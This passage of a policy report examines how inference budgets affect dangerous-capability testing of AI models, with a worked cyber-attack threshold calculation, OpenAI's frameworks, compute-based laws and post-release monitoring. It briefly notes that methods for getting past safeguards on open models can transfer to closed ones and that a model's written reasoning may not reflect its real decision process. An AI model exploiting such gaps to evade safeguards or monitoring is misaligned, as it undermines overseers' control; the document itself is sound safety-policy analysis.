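Testers can also save money by stopping runs that are clearly going to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts an agent's result from its early steps, using past runs by other agents on the same benchmark. It used more than 21,000 runs with known results. On one benchmark, its ranking of 16 agents matched the ranking from full runs except that three agents each moved one place.

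But a ranking can be right even when the success rates are wrong. The predictor also learns only from runs that already have results. If every past run on a task ended at 10 million tokens, it has no examples of agents that looked stuck at that point but succeeded at 40 million. It could then stop the runs that a safety tester most needs to see.

A tester might instead compare runs in which an agent happened to use more of its budget with runs in which it used less. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) did this for coding agents, measuring the computing time their experiments used. With the agent and model held fixed, runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This doesn't show that forcing an agent to use more would help, because an agent may keep going when its work is going well. The correlation was weaker among runs that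 had used more than half the budget, but narrowing the range of budget use could by itself weaken the correlation.

A larger budget can also make an agent's results worse. In a case study from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score was R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The agents received different amounts of information about the task.

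| Information given | Score with a smaller budget | Score with a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| How to use the interface | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| The full protocol | Matched the reference | Matched the reference |

Agents without information seem to have used the extra time to go further with a wrong approach. Those that knew the interface used the time better, and those with the protocol had no room left to improve. A tester could not have projected the other groups' results from measuring only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody has a general theory of when extra inference compute produces new information and when it only repeats noise.

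### Projecting from older models to newer ones

The evidence so far is against measuring one model at very large budgets and applying the shape of its curve to its successors, although this would be much cheaper than testing each model at those budgets. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets, while the later models generally kept improving up to larger ones. A tester who assumed that the later models would level off where the older ones did would have stopped too soon. Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in every period he studied, but the largest useful budget grew over time.

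Trends across models do not always hold either. In February, AISI estimated a trend for cyber time horizons. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed it, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on some individual tasks, so an older model's curve can overestimate or underestimate how well a newer model would carry out a particular attack.

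Brown suggests using a few very expensive runs to predict what cheaper runs will do later. He thinks a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. At 900-fold a year, the fastest of Epoch AI's estimates, it would still cost about $1,100, but the method would also work with a slower decline. It works best when the expensive run succeeds, since one genuine success proves that the capability exists. A single failure is only weak evidence that the capability is absent, and few testers could afford to repeat the run.

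Spending more doesn't always get test results sooner. Brown imagines models that work for months and can take in a trillion tokens of context, and says the only way to be sure what one does after a month is to run it for a month. Testers can spend a large budget in a day by starting thousands of runs at once, but they can't do the weeks of a single run at the same time, because what an agent does in the fourth week depends on what it did in the first three. If they have only a few days with a model before its release, they will have to estimate its behaviour over a month from a much shorter run.

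## Using the results to decide on release and access

A developer has to decide on a release with the results it has, even if some are rough guesses about budgets nobody has tried. Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on the budget. For instance, AISI's hypothetical model would cross a 20% threshold with 50 million tokens per run but not with 2 million.

### What a threshold has to specify

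A usable threshold must specify the harmful result, the actor, a budget, a success rate and a period of time. The actor determines how much skill and equipment the testers should assume. The budget is what that actor could spend on inference for the task.

The success rate should describe the actor's whole effort, including repeated runs. It should also allow for the number of people who might try. If 1,000 hobbyists each had a 1% chance of causing some harm, ten would succeed on average. The same 1% would be less worrying if only two or three organisations could try.

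The threshold needs a period of time because prices fall while the model is still on sale.

A complete threshold might therefore read: "One professional hacker with $5,000 to spend on inference has at least a 50% chance of breaking into a hardened company network within the next 12 months." A developer could reasonably choose a much lower probability for a harm as severe as an epidemic.

### A worked decision

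Suppose a developer applies that threshold to a new model, and also applies it with a hobbyist's budget of $500. Each budget is half the maximum that RAND sets for that actor's whole operation. The testers run a version of the model without safeguards on a simulated network, which they reset after each run. The model fails all 100 runs when each is capped at $2, but succeeds in 4 of 100 when the cap is $50. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every run under the larger cap costs the full $50.

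| Actor | Runs they can afford at $50 | Chance of at least one success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, $500 | 10 | 34% | 10% to 65% |
| Professional, $5,000 | 100 | 98% | 67% to almost 100% |

The ranges come from the small number of successes. Four successes in 100 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10% per run. Even at about 1%, the professional is over the 50% threshold. The hobbyist is probably under it today, but the testers can't be sure.

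A tester who stopped at $2 per run would have seen no successes and might have told the developer that the model was safe to release without further safeguards.

Falling prices make the hobbyist's result worse. To have a 50% chance, the hobbyist needs 17 runs, which cost $850 today. The time until $500 is enough depends on how many times cheaper inference becomes each year:

months until affordable = 12 × ln(850 / 500) / ln(yearly fall)

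If prices fall fourfold a year, the hobbyist crosses the threshold in less than five months. If they fall fiftyfold, it takes about seven weeks, although that rate mostly describes newer models catching up with older ones. Both times are well within the 12 months.

The developer should therefore treat the model as over the threshold for both actors and not release the weights. It could still sell access through an interface if its safeguards hold up against a capable person who spends several weeks trying to get past them. If they don't, it could start by selling only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

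The choice of success rate affects this decision as much as the budget does. If the threshold were 5% instead of 50%, a hobbyist would need only two runs, costing $100, to reach it, and the decision would not depend on future prices. If the threshold had applied only to hobbyists at today's prices and used the central estimate of 34%, the developer could have released the same model with no extra safeguards.

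### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. These are three of the thresholds, slightly shortened.

| Threshold | Actor | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | A novice with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats, with meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
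| High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Critical, cybersecurity | The model, working without human intervention or from a high-level goal | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

None of OpenAI's thresholds includes a budget, a success rate or a date by which the model would need to have the capability. OpenAI does consider cost when choosing which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not already have caused it at the same scale or cost with earlier tools.

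Brown wants preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and claims that developers' policies assume a model's capability depends mainly on its training. That claim is too strong for OpenAI. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. It also commits to testing with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, and treats the result as a lower bound.

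Brown's narrower point is fair, though. A model on its most capable setting can still run for ten minutes or ten days, and once or a thousand times. If OpenAI's threat model includes a state with $10 million to spend, its rule implies that the test should approximate that level of spending. A few hundred dollars may be enough if the adversary is a hobbyist. The framework gives no figure, so an outsider can't check whether a test met the rule.

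OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under European and Californian law. It says more about actors. The second of its three cyber tiers, for instance, describes a model that gives substantial help to "small organizations". It doesn't give budgets or success rates either. However, it is only the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for European purposes, and the full document may contain more.

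According to the same document, when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. This cautious rule is sensible, but it only works with a stated budget limit. If a model's capability is still rising at the largest budget tested, testers can't rule out that the model would succeed with a larger one. Without a limit, the rule could put nearly every such model over every threshold.

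OpenAI faced this kind of decision with GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

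In September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI, this meant that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. That description leaves open whether such an attack would cost $500 or $5 million. AISI's results on Zero Energy give a better idea of the cost, because that test closely resembles the part of the Critical threshold about attacking a hardened target from a high-level goal. The median cost there was $429 per run, near the low end of that range, although the network was simulated.

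### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A developer can also release a more capable system without training a new model, by selling a version of an existing model that costs more to run on each question. Google did this with Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3, and did not publish a separate model card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests) at launch. Critics objected that people could use the stronger system before seeing any safety results for it. Noam Brown replied that outsiders could probably have built the same thing from the base model.

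If Brown is right, the more important gap was in the base model's tests. Anyone with access to the model could have spent more on each question from the first day, so those tests should have covered what Deep Think could do. A separate card for Deep Think would then have repeated results that Google already had.

A card is still needed despite his reply. A developer may be able to build a better high-compute system than outsiders can, since it can train the model to work in it. Releasing the system also gives access to people who could not have built one. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when "significant new features" make the old one no longer reasonably applicable. A mode that spends far more compute would seem to qualify if the earlier tests hadn't reached the same budget.

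### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act puts additional duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26, together with a revenue threshold, to decide which companies must publish information about their safety practices. Developers can estimate training compute before a model is ready to test, and these thresholds exempt the great majority of AI models.

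This kind of threshold does not account for what users spend later. Ord argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if somebody used enough inference compute. At first they might do this for only a few important tasks, where they could afford to spend 100,000 times as much as usual. He also suggests that OpenAI's deep research system, built on o3, may have performed better than a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations would have without the extra inference.

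Adding a user's inference to the training total would not solve the problem, because the amount can be tiny compared with training. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time needs roughly 10^11 operations per token. A run of 50 million tokens then takes about 5 × 10^18 operations, or one two-millionth of the EU's threshold. Inference still makes a large difference to one task because the user concentrates it there.

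The usual reply is that training compute still limits what a model can do. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with more compute scored higher at any given inference budget, and a user needed 14 to 25 times as much inference to make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should leave room for the gains from inference. This is reasonable, but he compares models of different ages, so some of the advantage he attributes to training compute may come from newer methods.

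Lowering the threshold to leave room for higher spending per task would bring many more models under the rules. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates, a regulator would have to lower it to between about 2 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 operations to cover every model that could match a 10^25-operation model if its users spent 100 times as much on each task. MIRI's proposed treaty would require developers to declare training runs above an even lower threshold, 10^22 operations, and would prohibit those above 10^24.

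Ord wants to keep training thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He suggests a lower threshold only for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would avoid covering every small model but make the boundary harder to draw. Another option is to regulate models according to what they can do when tested with a large inference budget. Ord notes that existing EU law allows this, since the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities, but California's current law does not.

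These disagreements are partly about the purpose of a threshold. Training compute works fairly well as a first filter for deciding whose models need testing among the largest developers, whose best models are probably over the threshold anyway. It works badly as a measure of danger, because two users can get very different results from the same model. Once a model is over the threshold, the test budget matters more than the exact number of training operations. Ord reports that the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the AI Act, requires them to account for inference compute.

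A developer can also use inference for training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results. Ord notes that the EU's total includes this compute, but that its rule applies only once the developer puts the model on the European market. A developer could therefore have a much stronger model inside the company without regulators knowing.

### Declaring the inference budget

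In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model that already falls below the EU's threshold. He puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold, yet it matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. A model below the threshold can therefore be highly capable. The example is weaker evidence that inference compute explains R1's performance, because o1 also reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

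Caparelli Piochi proposes three changes, which he thinks the EU could add to its code of practice as technical annexes:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model.
- They would run dangerous-capability tests at several budgets, up to the largest one available after release.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning and let auditors see them on request.

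Testing up to the largest available budget would close the gap that the Deep Think release exposed. The declared figure is less useful because it applies to a single call, and Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. A developer could declare a modest limit per call and still sell a customer a run of a billion tokens. The declaration would be more useful to regulators if it covered the most that one customer could spend on a task or in a month.

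The proposal to keep records has a different weakness. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so an auditor who reads it may misunderstand why the model acted as it did. Caparelli Piochi accepts this and sees it as an unsolved research problem. The records would still show how long each run lasted and how many tokens it used, which is much of what an auditor needs to compare real use with the budgets in the tests.

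### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity after pre-training rather than by the compute that went into it (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki hopes that a common measure will help developers agree on safety standards.

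kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*, a news report in Russian, gives some of his figures. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it fell below 0.8, new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared that nobody had been able to predict from the number. Pachocki suggests that companies could agree not to go below certain levels until they have better ways to understand and control their models.

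Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. A limit on perplexity would account for this, unlike a limit on training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. But it shares the main weakness of training compute, because it stays the same when a model solves much harder problems by reasoning for longer.

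Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this would weaken a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52% as fast (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

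Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply to the best closed models, especially if a limit meant that developers could improve them only through better post-training and more inference. Developers would then probably put more effort into both, so the 52% estimate could understate how fast models would improve under a limit. Developers would still need to test the finished model at large budgets.

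### Controls after release

A developer that keeps the weights private can still control access after release. OpenAI lists three protections against malicious users: refusals by the model, monitoring to catch people before they do too much harm, and restricting access to people the developer trusts. The last two are especially useful when capability depends on spending, because a customer who wants a lot of inference has to buy it from a provider.

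Unusual spending is therefore a natural warning sign. A new customer who spends $100,000 on long runs that probe networks is worth investigating. But some misuse is too cheap to stand out. Irregular's two hacking challenges cost $224 and $965 per success, and many ordinary customers spend more than that.

Monitoring also produces false alarms, which a developer can reduce by monitoring only the accounts that spend the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a million accounts belong to people attempting serious misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand would produce 18 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. If the developer applied it only to the 5,000 accounts with the longest and most expensive security runs, and these included 15 of the 20, it would produce 13 or 14 correct warnings and about five false ones, few enough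 for investigators to examine each one properly. This check would miss the five attackers who spent little, so the developer would still need a cheaper one for all the other accounts.

Identity checks make spending easier to interpret, since a security company has good reasons to run expensive tests, while an anonymous customer may not. They also make it harder for one person to pose as many small customers. Ord warns that know-your-customer rules for computing providers will probably become less effective as inference spreads to more providers. This is less of a problem for a closed model, because the developer and its partners still control who can use it.

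Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Use by employees can reveal what a model does in very long runs, which testers with only a few days can't find out. Internal use also carries risks if the model misbehaves, and OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

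A developer could also limit how much each customer can spend, and raise the limit in stages. It might let new customers spend up to the amount that its tests covered, and allow more for customers it has checked or after it has tested further. The limit would have to apply to a customer's total spending, since a limit on each run would not stop anyone from starting many runs. The developer's tests would then cover at least as much spending as an unchecked customer was allowed, which few developers could claim today. Large customers would dislike the limit, and somebody with several accounts could exceed it.

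Finally, the developer must decide when to test again. OpenAI requires a new assessment after certain changes to how it offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and it reviews its tests as elicitation methods improve. Its list of examples doesn't include a lower price, although a tenfold cut gives every customer ten times the inference for the same money. Under its governance framework, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. One such condition could be that the cost per success falls below a stated amount. In the worked example, that would mean retesting when the price of a run falls from $50 to about $29, because a hobbyist can then afford 17 runs.

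### Why downloadable weights are different

A developer loses most of these controls when it releases a model's weights. It can't check who downloads them, see how much anyone spends, or limit how long a run lasts. It also can't withdraw the model if later testing gives a bad result, although that result could still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

The test before release therefore has to cover a much longer period. If better hardware and software cut the cost of running a given open model to a third each year, an attack that costs $27,000 today would cost $1,000 in three years, without any change to the model. A developer that wants to be sure the weights won't let hobbyists carry out such an attack within three years should test with at least 27 times a hobbyist's present budget. It should also allow for better scaffolds and fine-tuning, which could put the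 attack within a hobbyist's budget sooner.

Caparelli Piochi accepts that his proposed declaration can't set a limit for open-weight models, and suggests that their developers publish information about inference budgets in the model card. This would help a careful user or a regulator interpret the tests, but it would do nothing to stop misuse.

Releasing weights can affect closed models too. Bowen and colleagues note that people can study ways of getting past safeguards on an open model, and that some of these methods then work on closed ones.

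### Whether testing for rich actors holds back useful models

A state with $1 billion could probably get something dangerous out of almost any strong model. If developers had to show that no actor could do so at any price, they might never release a model, and hospitals, programmers and network defenders would lose the benefits of using it. The testing alone could cost more than most developers can afford.

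This is a good objection to using a single rule for all actors, but a much weaker one to measuring what each actor could do and choosing safeguards to match. Crossing a threshold doesn't have to prevent a model's release. OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, and it allows models at its High level to be released once the safeguards are good enough. It found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards.

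Developers can also consider how much a model adds to what an actor can already do. It may add little for a leading state and a great deal for a criminal gang. So a result that only a state could afford doesn't always justify the strictest safeguards, while a cheaper result may justify them even if the harm is smaller.

Comparing a model with what is already available could lower standards across the industry if every developer points to a rival's model. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would slow a decline in standards, but might not prevent one if several developers followed the same policy in turn.

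Some delay or loss of access for users is unavoidable. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it acknowledges that its newer requirements slow down releases. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It did not attribute that delay to tests with very large budgets, so the case is little guide to how many useful models such tests would hold back.
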